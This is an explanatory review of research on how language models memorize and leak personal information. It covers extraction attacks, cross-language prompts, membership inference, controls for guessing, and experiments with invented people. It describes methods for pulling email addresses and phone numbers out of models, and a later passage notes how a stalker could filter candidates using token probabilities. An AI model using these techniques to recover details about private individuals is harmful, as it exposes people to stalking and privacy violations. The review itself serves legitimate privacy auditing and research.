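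The comparison with the original model doesn't fully isolate memory of individuals, either. Fine-tuning can teach a model which cities and address formats are common in a dataset, which would improve its guesses about people who aren't in it. A test on invented users left out of the training data would show how much of the gain comes from learning these general patterns.

The researchers also made sure that the personal details appeared in the assistant's replies, which fine-tuning directly trains a model to produce. Details that appear only in what users type may be harder to recover. The leak also occurred in a closed model. When Furukawa and Oprea fine-tuned Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash through its commercial service, the success rate for recovering an email address from a name alone rose from 5.45% to 13.18%.

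### Asking in another language

Nazare and colleagues tested whether a model can output details from English web pages when the prompt is in another language. They had a language model translate their English prefixes into French, Italian, Spanish and German, keeping the structure and meaning as close as possible. To check that the translations weren't already online, they searched the web for 200 of them for each type of detail and found no exact matches. They gave the translated prefixes to the same seven models, using greedy decoding, and counted only details reproduced exactly.

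The table shows how many details each model leaked in French, as a share of the number it leaked in English.

| Model | Twitter handles | Email addresses | Phone numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 89.8% | 59.3% | 28.6% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 81.0% | 64.0% | 18.9% |
| GPT-J 6B | 41.8% | 16.7% | 3.6% |

Translating the text reduced extraction much less for Llama and Qwen, which were trained on many languages, than for GPT-J, which is mainly an English model. Nazare and colleagues conclude that multilingual models connect different versions of the same text through shared internal representations. As evidence, they show that for handles and email addresses, a close translation produced internal activations more similar to the original's than an English paraphrase did.

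Guessing could explain part of the pattern, though, because a translated prompt keeps the names of people and companies, which are cues to handles and email addresses. *Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?* (2026) examines how much such cues inflate leak counts. Phone numbers are much harder to guess, and they transferred worst. The 111 phone numbers that Llama 3.2 3B completed from French prompts are therefore the strongest evidence that memorized details carry over between languages.

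Changing the wording reduced leakage more than changing the language did. When the researchers paraphrased the English prefixes, the models leaked about a quarter to a third as many handles and email addresses. With paraphrases in another language, they leaked about a tenth as many. This offers some protection against an adversary who knows roughly what a page says about someone but doesn't have its text.

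### When an attack finds nothing

The same sensitivity to wording makes it hard to show that a model hasn't memorized something. Nasr and colleagues took the 1,000 longest passages they had extracted from GPT-3.5 Turbo and gave the model the beginning of each, which is the standard test for memorization. It completed only 3.5% of them, though it had output every one in response to a different prompt. A related model with less chat training completed 75%. Someone who ran only the standard test on GPT-3.5 Turbo would have missed nearly all of this memorized text.

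A tester can also miss a leak by chance. If the right prompt produces someone's address with a probability of 0.001, 37% of tests with 1,000 samples will never produce it. And a tester may fail to recognize a leak that does occur. When Nasr and colleagues searched the web by hand for 494 of GPT-3.5 Turbo's outputs, they found matches for 150, but their nine-terabyte collection contained matches for only 70. Makhlouf and colleagues could verify only details from Enron, so they didn't count a real address from elsewhere in the Pile.

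An extraction test gives a lower bound on what a model has memorized. A tester who can see token probabilities can directly calculate how likely the model is to output a known address, which avoids the problem of unlucky samples. But that probability applies to only one prompt, and a different prompt might give a much higher one.

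## Telling memory from guesswork

Extraction tests can also overcount leaks by including correct guesses. For example, a model can work out an email address from a company's naming pattern, even for someone who joined the company after the model's training ended. To show that a correct answer came from memory, a researcher needs to know how often the model would have been right if it had retained nothing about the person.

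### Prompting with a passage or with a name

*Are Large Pre-Trained Language Models Leaking Your Personal Information?* was the first paper to separate memorization from association. By its definition, a model has memorized an email address if it passes the standard prefix test, producing the address when prompted with the text that precedes it in the training data. The model can associate the address with its owner if someone who has never seen that data can extract it with their own prompt, usually one containing the owner's name. Association puts a particular person at greater risk, because anyone who got the prefix from a public page can already read the address there.

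The researchers collected 3,238 pairs of names and email addresses from the Enron emails, leaving out addresses at the company's own domain. They tested GPT-Neo, a family of open models that EleutherAI trained on the Pile. The table shows results for the largest version, with 2.7 billion weights.

| What the model received | Correct addresses |
|---|---|
| The 200 tokens before the address in the training data | 285 (8.80%) |
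| "the email address of [name] is" | 1 (0.03%) |
| The name and "[mailto:" | 0 |
| The same, after the header of a forwarded message | 40 (1.24%) |
| The name, the domain and five example addresses at that domain | 1,200 (37.06%) |

The last row is the weakest evidence of memory, even though it looks like the worst leak. A short program that copied the most common naming pattern from the five examples got 1,517 addresses right (46.85%). All but 17 of the model's 1,200 correct answers also followed a standard pattern.

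The two "mailto" prompts contain the same name, so a model that linked names to addresses should do about equally well on both. The header probably helped because it reproduced more of the text that surrounded addresses in the training emails. The researchers concluded that GPT-Neo had memorized many addresses but could link few of them to their owners. They had found the header by looking at the training data, which an outsider might not be able to do.

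To check whether the 40 correct answers were guesses, the researchers ran the same prompt on as many Enron addresses as in the original test, this time using ones that weren't in the training data. Accuracy fell to 0.19%, or about six addresses, so guessing explains perhaps six of the 40 correct answers, and the rest probably came from memory.

### Scoring the cues in a prompt

*Do LLMs Really Memorize Personally Identifiable Information?*, by a team at Aalborg University, proposes a more general control called Cue-Resistant Memorization. It scores how much of the answer the prompt already contains:

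overlap = length of the longest unbroken string shared by prompt and answer ÷ length of the answer

The calculation ignores capitals and punctuation. If the answer is the phone number 555-0142 and the prompt contains the fax number 555-0143, the first six of the seven digits match, so the overlap is 0.86 and the model only has to supply the last digit. For email addresses, the researchers score the parts before and after the @ sign separately and average the scores, giving more weight to the longer part.

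They then calculate the hit rate only for items with an overlap below some threshold τ:

HR(τ) = correct answers with overlap below τ ÷ all items with overlap below τ

The team applied this to three multilingual mGPT models, whose training corpus is public. They took about 49,000 records in 32 languages from that corpus, each with a name, an email address and a phone number. They then gave the models the 100 tokens before each detail. The largest model, with 13 billion weights, completed 527 email addresses (1.08%) and 118 phone numbers (0.23%).

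Most of these answers came from prompts that already contained much of the answer. The average overlap between prompt and answer was 0.90 for the email addresses the model got right and 0.50 for those it missed. For phone numbers, the averages were 0.85 and 0.18. Below an overlap of 0.5, the model got almost no email addresses right. Many of the correct phone numbers followed a fax number or a neighbouring extension that differed by a digit or two. Half of them were French, because the French data contained many near-duplicate numbers.

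The models revealed even less when given only a name, and none of the three produced a correct phone number that way. The largest model produced 172 correct email addresses from prompts that included a person's name and, in some cases, their phone number. Of these, 143 were Gmail addresses, most of which roughly spelled out the owner's name.

The team's best evidence comes from comparing the training records with 16,826 records whose email addresses were not in the training set. At any given overlap threshold, the largest model's hit rate was almost the same for both groups. If memory had contributed a lot, the hit rate would have been much higher for the training records.

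### Whether earlier leaks were guesses

The Aalborg team concludes that cues explain earlier reports of leaked personal details better than memory does. This conclusion is convincing for mGPT but less so for other models.

The mGPT models are small and old, and the larger two divide their capacity among 61 languages, so they may have memorized very little. In the English tests by Nazare and colleagues, GPT-J completed phone numbers at about 70 times mGPT's rate. Those prompts were twice as long, and some may have included a fax number nearly identical to the phone number, but such pairs would have to be very common to explain so large a gap. The Aalborg team also ran GPT-J on the Enron emails, where it completed 333 addresses. The average overlap was 0.77 for the addresses it completed and 0.55 for those it missed, so cues separated the two groups less clearly than they did for mGPT.

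Fine-tuned models provide clearer evidence of memory. In *On the Effectiveness of Membership Inference in Targeted Data Extraction*, Al Sahili, Chehab and Tajeddine (2025) fine-tuned two small models on Enron emails and had them complete phone numbers from the preceding text. Alibaba's Qwen2.5 1.5B completed 44.8% of the numbers from emails that appeared once in the fine-tuning data and 94.4% of those from emails that appeared five times. Repeating an email in training doesn't add cues to the prompt, so guessing can't explain the increase.

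A high overlap doesn't show that the model guessed, because it may have memorized an address that it could also have guessed. Dropping such items removes the doubtful cases from the count but doesn't show how many were memorized. Researchers can estimate that share for a group by comparing with records the model wasn't trained on, but not for any one person.

A low overlap doesn't rule out guessing, because the score only compares characters. In the results for the largest mGPT model, one Belarusian email address has an overlap of zero. It could still be a guess, because a name written in Cyrillic shares no characters with an address that spells it in Latin letters. The same results include an English phone number with an overlap of 0.20 and a Swedish one with 0.33, which are much harder to explain without memory. Such cases are rare, but each could matter a great deal to the number's owner.

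The researchers also asked for lists of phone numbers without naming anyone. The largest model produced 2,074 real ones, 0.28% of what it wrote, a share they consider negligible. The figure is hard to interpret because random digits in the right format will sometimes be somebody's number. A comparison with randomly generated numbers would help.

Personal facts also include home towns, jobs and native languages, which a prompt can hint at without spelling them out. For example, a model could guess "Helsinki" from a prompt that mentions Aino takes the metro to work, even though the prompt and the answer share no long string. Tests of whether a model remembers such facts therefore need to control for hints in meaning as well as overlaps in spelling.

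### Correcting for guesses with fictional names

One such control is to ask the same questions about invented people. An invented person has no true answers, so the researcher pairs each one with a real person and scores the model's answers about both against the facts about the real person. If Aino's native language is Finnish, "Finnish" counts as correct for her and for the invented woman paired with her. Any correct answers about an invented person must come from the name, the question or population statistics.

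Suppose a model gets the native language right for 80% of real names and 70% of matched fictional ones. Let k be the share of real people whose language it has retained. It gets all of these right and guesses the rest with the success rate it had on fictional names:

0.80 = k + (1 − k) × 0.70

Solving for k gives the corrected score:

k = (0.80 − 0.70) ÷ (1 − 0.70) = 1/3

Of 1,000 real people, the model has retained the answer for about 333 and correctly guesses 467 of the other 667, for a total of 800 correct answers. Subtracting the 70% guessing rate from the 80% overall accuracy understates retention, giving 10% instead of about 33%, because the model would have guessed most of the retained answers correctly anyway.

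The correction magnifies sampling error. With 100 names in each group, the 95% confidence interval for the 10-point gap runs from about −2 to 22 points, so the model may have retained nothing. With 1,000 names in each group, the interval narrows to about 6 to 14 points.

The result also depends on how well the real and invented names are matched. Paired names should suggest the same nationality, gender and generation, since these help a model guess. They should also be about equally common and split into a similar number of tokens. Apart from the name, the prompts must be identical, including any answer options, because their wording can make some answers more likely whatever the name. Researchers should count refusals separately, because if a model declines to discuss real people but answers freely about invented ones, its corrected score will be too low and may even be negative.

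A fictional name should be about as common as the real name it is matched to, and it shouldn't belong to anyone in the training data. These two requirements conflict because a combination of names that nobody has is probably rarer than the real name. Real people who are absent from the training data make better controls, similar to the unseen addresses in the GPT-Neo test. Finding them requires a searchable copy of the data, which outsiders rarely have for commercial models.

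### Testing whether a text was in the training data

Membership inference tests whether a model trained on a particular text, whether or not it can reproduce that text. Aino might use it to find out whether a developer had trained on her conference biography. The simplest version uses the model's loss, which measures how poorly it predicts a text of n tokens:

loss = −(1/n) × [log p(t₁) + log p(t₂ | t₁) + … + log p(tₙ | t₁ … tₙ₋₁)]

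Training on a text lowers its loss, so the tester treats a low loss as a sign of membership. But a stock phrase has a low loss even if the model never saw that copy of it, and an unusual poem has a high loss even if it did. A reference model that hasn't trained on the text can correct for this:

score = loss under the reference model − loss under the target model

Researchers usually summarize such tests with the AUC (area under the curve), the probability that a randomly chosen training text scores higher than a randomly chosen text from outside the training data. An AUC of 0.5 means the test does no better than chance, and an AUC of 1 means it separates the two groups perfectly.

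Some early results looked impressive because the two groups of texts differed in other ways. *CheckMIABench* (Wang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark that compared Wikipedia articles from before 2017 with articles from after the start of 2023. A program that only counted words, without using the language model, learned to tell the old articles from the new ones, catching 94.7% of the older articles while wrongly flagging 5% of the newer ones.

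To avoid this, Wang and colleagues used copies of models saved partway through training. Because the developers had shuffled the data, the texts just before and just after the save point should be alike, except that the saved model had trained only on the earlier ones. On this test, programs without access to the model performed at chance. Six published membership tests on Pythia models with up to 2.8 billion weights did no better, with AUCs from 0.487 to 0.513, none significantly above 0.5.

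The Aalborg team tried eight methods on passages containing email addresses and got AUCs mostly between 0.50 and 0.60. These scores may slightly overstate the methods' performance, because the team replaced any AUC below 0.5 with one minus its value, so random variation could only raise the scores.

### What stronger tests find

These failures could mean that training on a text leaves no trace, or that it leaves one the tests are too weak to detect. Banaei, Shahzad and colleagues (2026) tried to distinguish these explanations in *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence*. They repeated the official 50-billion-token final stage of pretraining for OLMo 2 1B, an open model from the Allen Institute for AI, but added one document, chosen at random, from each of 7,814 pairs. They matched the documents in each pair on source, length and how hard they were for the model to predict. The institute's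 own model was a nearly ideal reference because it had trained on the same data without the added documents.

Among documents that the model had not seen before, a single exposure raised the average log-probability per token by 0.022 more than it rose for the held-out partner, making each token about 2% more likely. But arXiv papers that the researchers never inserted also gained 0.042, nearly twice the effect of inserting a particular arXiv paper, because the model had trained on other papers like them. A tester who only compared the two models' losses could easily mistake familiarity with academic prose for evidence that a paper was in the training data.

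With the ideal reference model, the AUC was 0.767. But when Banaei and colleagues set a single threshold that wrongly flagged 1% of the held-out documents, the test caught only 3.8% of the documents in the training data. A refined score caught 8.8%, and setting a separate threshold for each type of source raised this to 31.4%. Methods without a reference model stayed within 0.07 of chance. Later chat training left 89% of the average effect intact.

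*Strong Membership Inference Attacks on Massive Datasets and (Moderately) Large Language Models* (Hayes, Shumailov and colleagues, 2025) also found real but limited traces. It used LiRA, which compares a text's loss under many reference models, some trained with the text and some without it. With 128 reference models and one pass through the data, the AUC stayed below 0.7 for every model size tried, up to a billion weights. Training one model for ten passes raised the AUC from 0.573 to 0.797.

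A variant of this comparison scores each text's memorization as the difference in average loss between models that trained on it and models that didn't. In *The Model's Language Matters*, Mishra, Boutet and Magnana (2025) calculated this score for small models fine-tuned on medical sentences in four languages. Most sentences scored near zero, but 5–8% of the English and Italian ones showed measurable memorization.

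Even if a model's weights hold a trace of a text, an outsider may not be able to extract it. Hayes and colleagues examined the 1,000 texts that LiRA, a membership inference attack, ranked as most likely to be in the training data, and 713 of them were. Even for the easiest of these to extract, an adversary with the first 50 tokens would need more than 230,000 attempts for a 90% chance of producing the next 50. Membership inference and extraction therefore measure different risks.

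### From one document to many

A membership test also produces many false alarms when few of the candidate texts were in the training data. If 100 of 10,000 documents were in the training data, a test that catches 3.8% of them and wrongly flags 1% of the rest will flag about four documents correctly and 99 incorrectly. *Revisiting the LiRA Membership Inference Attack Under Realistic Assumptions* (2026) found that LiRA has the same problem. Its precision fell from near perfect to much lower when the models weren't overfitted and members were as rare as they would be in practice. The paper recommends using LiRA to rank texts by risk rather than to decide whether each one was in the training data.

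Combining many documents gives much better results. Banaei and colleagues calculated that, with their ideal reference, 13 matched pairs are enough for an 80% chance of detecting that a model trained on a collection, at the usual 5% significance level. If the reference is instead the publicly released model from before the final training stage, 87 pairs are needed.

A membership test is therefore more likely to work for Quillfern, who has written thousands of comments, than for Celeste, who has one directory entry. Forum comments are shorter than most of the documents in the experiment, so the test would probably need more of them. The tester would also need similar comments that the model certainly didn't train on. Using Quillfern's newer comments would repeat the flaw that undermined the Wikipedia benchmark, because they differ from the older ones in date and topic.

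### Testing a single detail

A document-level test can't show whether the model retained the phone number in a document or only the text around it. In *EL-MIA*, Satvaty, Verberne and Turkmen (2025) therefore tested individual details. They trained Pythia models on sentences with labelled personal details, such as names and phone numbers. They then replaced one detail in each sentence with another of the same type and tested whether the models' probabilities revealed which version was the original.

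Ordinary loss was barely better than chance after one pass through the data, with an AUC of at most 0.526. The researchers did better by comparing each detail with five alternatives:

score = log p(detail | sentence) − log(average p(alternative | sentence))

The alternatives matched the detail in type, number of tokens, capitalization and approximate frequency. A version that also used the words after the detail reached AUCs between 0.545 and 0.636, depending on the model and the replacement details.

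The highest figure comes from a test that used replacement details the model had never trained on. The same model scored 0.605 when the replacements came from elsewhere in its training data. The difference is probably partly because, in the first test, the model could recognize a familiar phone number without linking it to the right sentence. The lower figure is more relevant to a private person, since the harm usually comes from connecting a detail to its owner. The method also worked best on details with few possible values, such as sex or a currency code, which do little to identify anyone.

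Membership scores are more useful for checking an answer a model has already produced. Al Sahili and colleagues had GPT-Neo 1.3B generate 20 continuations for each of 1,000 training passages, chosen to be fairly easy to extract, and tried 11 ways of picking the true one. Choosing the continuation with the highest probability was correct for 50.8% of passages, and the best method was correct for 51.0%. The scores were better at judging whether the top choice was correct. Plain probability reached an AUC of 0.826, and a method that compared the continuation's probability with and without the preceding passage reached 0.879. For phone numbers from the two fine-tuned models, plain probability reached 0.906 and 0.913.

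A stalker with access to token probabilities could therefore discard many wrong phone numbers without calling them. But a high probability doesn't show that the model memorized the number, since a fax number in the prompt would also make the correct phone number more probable.

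## How much exposure a person needs to be remembered

A single conference biography gives a model far less opportunity to learn about someone than a thousand forum comments. *Large Language Models Struggle to Learn Long-Tail Knowledge* (2022), an early attempt to measure this effect, counted the training documents that mention both the subject of a question and its answer, and found that models answer more accurately when there are more such documents. Larger models did better on rarely mentioned facts, but the paper estimated that models would have to grow by many orders of magnitude to do well on questions about them.

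In *Predictable Confabulations*, Smith, Shock and colleagues (2026) checked more than 8,900 scholarly references from 38 models. Across 16 of those models, model size and how often the topic appeared in the training data together explained 60% of the variation in recall.

Counts of a person's mentions don't isolate the effect of repetition, because people with many web pages are also more likely to have the same fact stated in several wordings. *LMEnt* (2025), which tracked mentions for a model with a billion weights, concluded that frequency alone doesn't determine which facts a model learns or forgets. To find out what does, researchers invent people and control how often they appear in the training data.

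### Adding invented people to the data

*Hubble* (Wei, Godbole and colleagues, 2025) reports the largest such experiment. The researchers trained models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights on 100 billion or 500 billion tokens of web text. For each combination of model size and token count, they trained one model on the unmodified text and another on the same text with insertions. The insertions included template biographies of fictional people, with details such as a birthplace, university and email address. They randomly assigned each biography to appear 0, 1, 4, 16, 64 or 256 times.

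When a biography appeared 16 times in 100 billion tokens of training data, the 8-billion-parameter model supplied a missing detail with close to 100% accuracy if the prompt contained the rest of the biography. Accuracy was much lower when the prompt contained only the name. Some of the correct answers were guesses, since models not trained on the biographies could also often infer a nationality from a name.

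Membership tests detect a biography more reliably the more often it appears in the training data. For the 8-billion-weight model trained on 500 billion tokens, a test based on loss separated inserted biographies from unused ones with an AUC of 0.54 at one copy, 0.65 at four, 0.90 at 16 and 1.0 at 64. The smaller model needed roughly four times as many copies for similar scores, reaching 0.70 at 16 and 0.93 at 64.

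Wei and colleagues also inserted chat logs, which are closer to Quillfern's case. In each log, a user with a random username chatted in keeping with a persona, such as a dancer who hates country music, but the training data never included the persona description. Given a username and ten personas, the models did little better than chance at picking the right persona. They did better at the reverse task. Given a persona and ten usernames, the larger model picked the right username for 34% of the chats it had seen 64 times, compared with 10% by chance.

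Selvam and Ghosh (2025) used more varied text in *PANORAMA*. They had a language model write articles, social media posts, reviews, adverts and other texts based on 9,674 invented profiles. They then trained an existing model, Mistral 7B, on a subset of these texts, repeating each one 1, 5, 10 or 25 times. Given the beginning of a text, the model closely matched the rest in 8.8% of cases after one exposure, 35.2% after five, 40.0% after ten and 51.2% after 25.

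These rates are probably higher than they would be in ordinary pretraining, because the model saw the invented texts last and without web text mixed in. A close match can still contain a wrong phone number. The result for every type of text is a multiple of 4%, which suggests that Selvam and Ghosh tested only about 25 of each, so small differences between types mean little.

*LACUNA* (2026), a later testbed that uses 1,200 of the same profiles, shows how much text researchers use when they need strong memorization. It mixes 1.4 billion tokens of personal data, including many questions and answers about the invented people, into 4.3 billion tokens of ordinary training text. That is more than a million tokens of personal data per person. After training, the researchers keep only the profiles that the model has memorized.

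### How often, compared with everything else

A given number of copies has less effect in a larger corpus. In nearly all of Wei and colleagues' tests, the model trained on 500 billion tokens memorized less than the one trained on 100 billion, although both were trained on the same insertions. Frequency relative to the rest of the data therefore seems to matter more than the raw count.

This helps explain two results that otherwise look contradictory. In *What the Loss Curve Misses*, Lu and Zhang (2026) mixed biographies of 20,000 invented people into web text, for a total of one billion tokens. Each person appeared between 1 and 256 times, in varying words. Their small model rarely learned facts that appeared eight times or fewer, but its recall rose from about 20% at roughly 10 exposures to about 80% at roughly 100.

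Gu, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Data Mixing Can Induce Phase Transitions in Knowledge Acquisition*, trained a model with 70 million weights on a mixture in which 320,000 biographies made up 20% of the text. After 512 billion tokens, it had been trained on each biography about 3,000 times but could recall almost nothing from them. A model with 410 million weights, trained on 1.28 million biographies, also recalled almost nothing when they made up 30% of the text, but recalled 80% of the facts when they made up 40%.

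The table converts these results to exposures per billion tokens.

| Study | Weights | Exposures per person | Per billion tokens | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Lu and Zhang | 42.5 million | 10 to 100 in 1 billion tokens | 10 to 100 | 20% to 80% |
| Gu and colleagues | 70 million | About 3,000 in 512 billion | 6 | Near zero |
| Gu and colleagues | 410 million | About 100 in 32 billion | 3 | 80% |
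| Wei and colleagues | 8 billion | 16 in 100 billion | 0.16 | Near 100%, given the rest of the biography |

The tests differ, so only the broad pattern is reliable. Relative to the amount of training text, Gu and colleagues' 3,000 exposures were less frequent than Lu and Zhang's ten, and larger models can learn from much lower frequencies. At 0.16 exposures per billion tokens, a person's biography would have to appear about 2,400 times in the 15 trillion tokens used to train Llama 3.1 405B. A model of that size could probably learn it from fewer copies, but none of these experiments used a model nearly that large.

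When a personal detail appears fewer than ten times in the training data, the number of copies may not reliably predict how easily it can be recovered. Furukawa and Oprea grouped personal details in their fine-tuning data by number of copies, all below ten, and found that more copies didn't consistently make a detail easier to recover. The type of detail and its relationship to the prompt also mattered.

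Memorization also depends on when the text appears in training. Wei and colleagues trained versions of the smaller model with the insertions confined to one part of training. When all the insertions came in the first quarter, the finished model had not memorized them. When they came in the last quarter, it memorized more than a model trained with the insertions spread throughout. If a developer shuffles the data, chance determines whether Aino's biography comes early or late.

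The number format used in training also affects how much exposure a model needs. Lu and Zhang repeated their experiment with simulated four-bit arithmetic, a way to make training cheaper. The model then needed about 1.5 times as many exposures to reach the same recall, although its loss on ordinary web text was only 2% worse. Outsiders can rarely find out such details or count mentions in a commercial model's training data, so they rely on substitutes such as how much someone has posted or the model's own rating of how familiar the person is.

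### One page, or the same facts in several wordings

A model can learn to recite a biography without being able to answer questions about it. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) showed this in *Physics of Language Models* with 100,000 invented people. Each had a six-sentence biography giving their date and city of birth, university, subject, employer and city of work. They trained a small model from scratch on all the biographies, then fine-tuned it on questions and answers about half of the people to teach it the question format. They tested it on questions about the other half.

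| Biographies of each person in pretraining | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One, with the facts in a fixed order | 9.7% |
| One, with its sentences shuffled once | 4.4% |
| Five orderings of the same sentences | 70% |
| Five wordings, with the facts in a fixed order | 41% |
| Five wordings, each shuffled | 96.6% |

In the first row, the model had seen each biography 540 times and could complete it almost perfectly. Further fine-tuning and a model five times larger didn't solve the problem.

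To find out why, Allen-Zhu and Li trained simple classifiers to predict each fact from the model's internal activations at different points in a biography. With one fixed biography per person, a classifier could identify the employer only about 2% of the time until just before the employer's name appeared, when its accuracy jumped to nearly 100%. The model had linked the employer to the whole preceding text, including the birth date and university, rather than to the person's name. When the biographies varied in wording and order, the classifiers could predict nearly all six facts immediately after the name.

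Someone with a single web page resembles the people in the first two rows, except that a model may train on the page only once. Even if the model retains some of the page, a user who types only the person's name may not be able to retrieve it. This fits the earlier GPT-Neo test, in which the model completed hundreds of email addresses when given their original context but only one when given a plain sentence with the owner's name.

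However, pages about other people can help a model use a single page about someone. Allen-Zhu and Li added another 100,000 people to the training data, each with five varied biographies. Accuracy for the people with one biography rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although the text about them hadn't changed. Adding general text from Wikipedia and books didn't help in this way, so the extra biographies apparently have to be similar in form. This might affect Aino, because her conference biography resembles those of famous linguists, who have dozens. It is less likely to help a model use Celeste's directory entry, since directories rarely describe anyone in several ways.

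Including question-and-answer text in pretraining can also help. When Allen-Zhu and Li did this for half of the people, the model correctly answered 86.6% of questions about the other half, who still had only one fixed biography each. But these experiments repeated each biography many times during training, so they don't show that a model can learn about a person from reading one page once.

Wei and colleagues found a similar benefit from varied wording in ordinary web text. They trained another 8-billion-weight model in which every copy of a biography was a different paraphrase. At high copy counts, this model was better at supplying details from a name alone than the model trained on identical copies. When the prompt contained the rest of the original biography, it scored 89%, compared with 100% for the model trained on identical copies. The paraphrases seem to have produced a weaker memory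 of the text but a stronger link between the facts and the name.

### Retained facts that a question doesn't reach

A failure to answer can mean that a model never learned a fact, or that the question didn't bring it out. In *Can a Language Model Learn Facts Continually in Its Weights?* (2026), researchers taught a small model facts one after another over twenty rounds of fine-tuning, and repeated this with different random seeds. After the last round, in 54 cases, the model failed every test question about a fact it had been taught through repeated training on the same statement. In the median case, the log-probability of the model stating the fact had kept 69% of the increase from when it was taught.

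Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026), in *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, looked for the same gap in commercial models, using 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as retained if a model could usually supply it when given the article text before it. They counted it as known only if the model could also answer four differently worded questions about it. Two of these questions gave the answer and asked for the subject.

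GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro retained 95–98% of the facts but could not directly recall about a quarter to a third of them. Gemini 3 Pro retained 94.5% of the facts from the least-viewed fifth of Wikipedia pages and 99.5% of those from the most-viewed fifth. Recall differed much more. Without reasoning, the model could recall 63.3% of the retained facts from the least-viewed pages and 84.6% of those from the most-viewed.

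Letting the model write out its reasoning before answering raised recall by 20.1 percentage points for the rare facts and 11.3 for the popular ones. Reasoning also helped with reversed questions, which resemble attempts to identify a person from a description. GPT-5's recall was lower on these than on direct questions, but reasoning narrowed the gap from 9 points to 2.

The retention test does not show that current models retain 95% of what they have read about private people. Developers are likely to include even obscure Wikipedia articles in training data, and other websites copy them, but private individuals don't have Wikipedia articles. The test also supplies about 100 words of context, which may help a large model guess. The researchers tried to exclude guessable facts, and the smallest model they tested failed on 85% of the facts, so easy guesses probably account for little of the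 result. But they had no matched set of facts that the models could not have seen.

In *Thinking to Recall*, Gekhman, Aharoni and colleagues (2026) investigated why reasoning helps with questions that need no step-by-step deduction. They switched reasoning on and off in three models and sampled up to 100 answers to each question. Reasoning made at least one correct answer more likely, in some cases nearly twice as likely.

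Part of the benefit of reasoning came from the extra computation. When the researchers replaced Gemini 2.5 Flash's reasoning with "Let me think.", repeated to the same length, its accuracy on one set of questions rose from 20.6% to 26.2%. The content of the reasoning mattered more. Models tended to list related facts before answering. When the researchers removed statements that revealed the answer and gave a model a short list of the remaining facts, it recovered most of the gain with reasoning switched off.

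Reasoning can also lead a model to wrong answers. Gekhman and colleagues found that answers were more likely to be wrong when the reasoning contained invented facts. A model might recall Aino's institute and then her city, but it may have no true facts about Celeste to start from, and one invented detail could lead to another. A privacy test with reasoning switched off may therefore miss facts that a user could obtain, while a test with it switched on also needs to count false statements.

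### Capacity and who gets a share of it

A model's size limits how much information it can hold. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, measured this limit by training models on random data. Such data contains no patterns to learn, so a model can only get better at predicting it by memorizing it. The amount memorized stopped growing at about 3.6 bits per weight. They tested models with up to 1.5 billion weights.

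Other estimates are lower. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an earlier estimate of 2 bits per weight, measured using invented facts. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) reports about 0.8 bits per weight from an experiment modelled on Morris and colleagues'.

Even at the lowest estimate of storage capacity, a large model could hold facts about many people. A random eight-digit phone number takes about 27 bits to store, and a date of birth about 15. At 20 bits per fact, 20 facts about a person would take 400 bits. A model with 405 billion weights could in principle store that much about 800 million people at 0.8 bits per weight, or 3.6 billion people at 3.6 bits per weight. In practice, it also has to store grammar, programming languages and everything else in its training data.

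Gu and colleagues compare the allocation of this capacity to packing a knapsack, where the best strategy is to take the items worth the most for their size. Training reduces a model's average prediction error, so a fact is worth storing according to how often it comes up and how much error it removes. In a simplified version of their argument, a fact that takes h bits to store removes about h bits of error each time it appears. If it appears with frequency f, then

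value per bit of capacity = (f × h) ÷ h = f

A fact is worth storing only if it saves more bits than the same capacity would save if used for something else. Storing a phone number that appears once in a trillion tokens saves about 27 bits in total. Storing a punctuation rule that saves a hundredth of a bit once every thousand tokens saves 10 million bits over the same trillion tokens, so the rule is a better use of capacity even if it takes thousands of bits to store.

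This explains why recall jumped suddenly in Gu and colleagues' experiments. All the invented people appeared equally often, so they crossed the threshold together. It also explains why larger models remember rarer people. A larger model can learn the more valuable patterns and still have capacity left for less valuable ones, such as facts about people who are rarely mentioned. Doubling a model's capacity therefore makes someone just below the old threshold easy to recall, but it may make no difference to Celeste.

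The argument assumes that training allocates capacity perfectly, which real training doesn't. GPT-2 is a counterexample because it reproduced six usernames from a single training document, despite being a small model by current standards.

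## What models say when given an ordinary person's name

Outsiders can't count how often a person appears in a commercial model's training data. A name-based audit doesn't require that count, because auditors give the model a name and check the claims it generates against the truth. A landlord curious about a tenant would do something similar.

### Ranking a true fact among false ones

*What Should LLMs Forget?* (Staufer, 2025) introduces WikiMem, a dataset for finding out which facts a model associates with a particular person. People need to know what those facts are before they can ask a developer to delete them. WikiMem draws on Wikidata, a public database that volunteers maintain, and covers 243 properties of people, from occupation and spouse to blood type and criminal convictions. For each property, it has probe sentences in several wordings, with gaps for a name and a value, and 100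 values taken from other people's entries.

To test whether a model links Aino to her profession, a tester would:

1. Fill in "Aino's occupation is linguist", then 100 versions with other occupations, such as nurse or carpenter.
2. Calculate the model's surprise at each sentence, which is the negative logarithm of the sentence's probability.
3. Correct each result for what the model would expect of other people.
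4. Rank the occupations and count a success if "linguist" comes first.
5. Repeat this with ten paraphrases of the sentence.

The correction in step 3 uses a generic subject, such as "This person", and scrambled versions of the name, such as "Enaj Doe" for "Jane Doe". If S(name, v) is the model's surprise at a sentence with that name and the value v, then

score(v) = [S(generic, v) − S(name, v)] − α × average of [S(generic, v) − S(scrambled name, v)]

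Staufer sets α to 1, which makes the generic terms cancel:

score(v) = average S(scrambled name, v) − S(name, v)

A value scores well if the real name makes it more likely than scrambled versions of the name do. "Teacher" may be likely after any name, but "linguist" can score higher if only Aino's real name makes "linguist" more likely.

Using a scrambled name as a baseline corrects for only some of the cues in the real name. "Enaj" no longer looks like a woman's name, so "female" could score well for Jane even if the model has retained nothing about her. If the scrambled name is too close to the original, it may still lead the model to facts about the real person, and the correction then subtracts some of what the model remembers about them.

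Staufer tested 15 models on five properties of 200 people, half with a large web presence and half with a small one. Llama 3.1 8B scored 38.8% for the well-known group and 22.4% for the lesser-known group. This scoring penalizes a fact if the model ranks the true value first in only some wordings. When Staufer counted a fact as a success if any wording worked, the model's rate for the well-known group rose above 80%. Chance successes are more likely under this second measure, because a random ranking would put the true value first about 1% of the time in one wording but about 10% in at least one of 11 independent wordings. The second measure may still suit a privacy test better, because a stalker needs only one wording that works.

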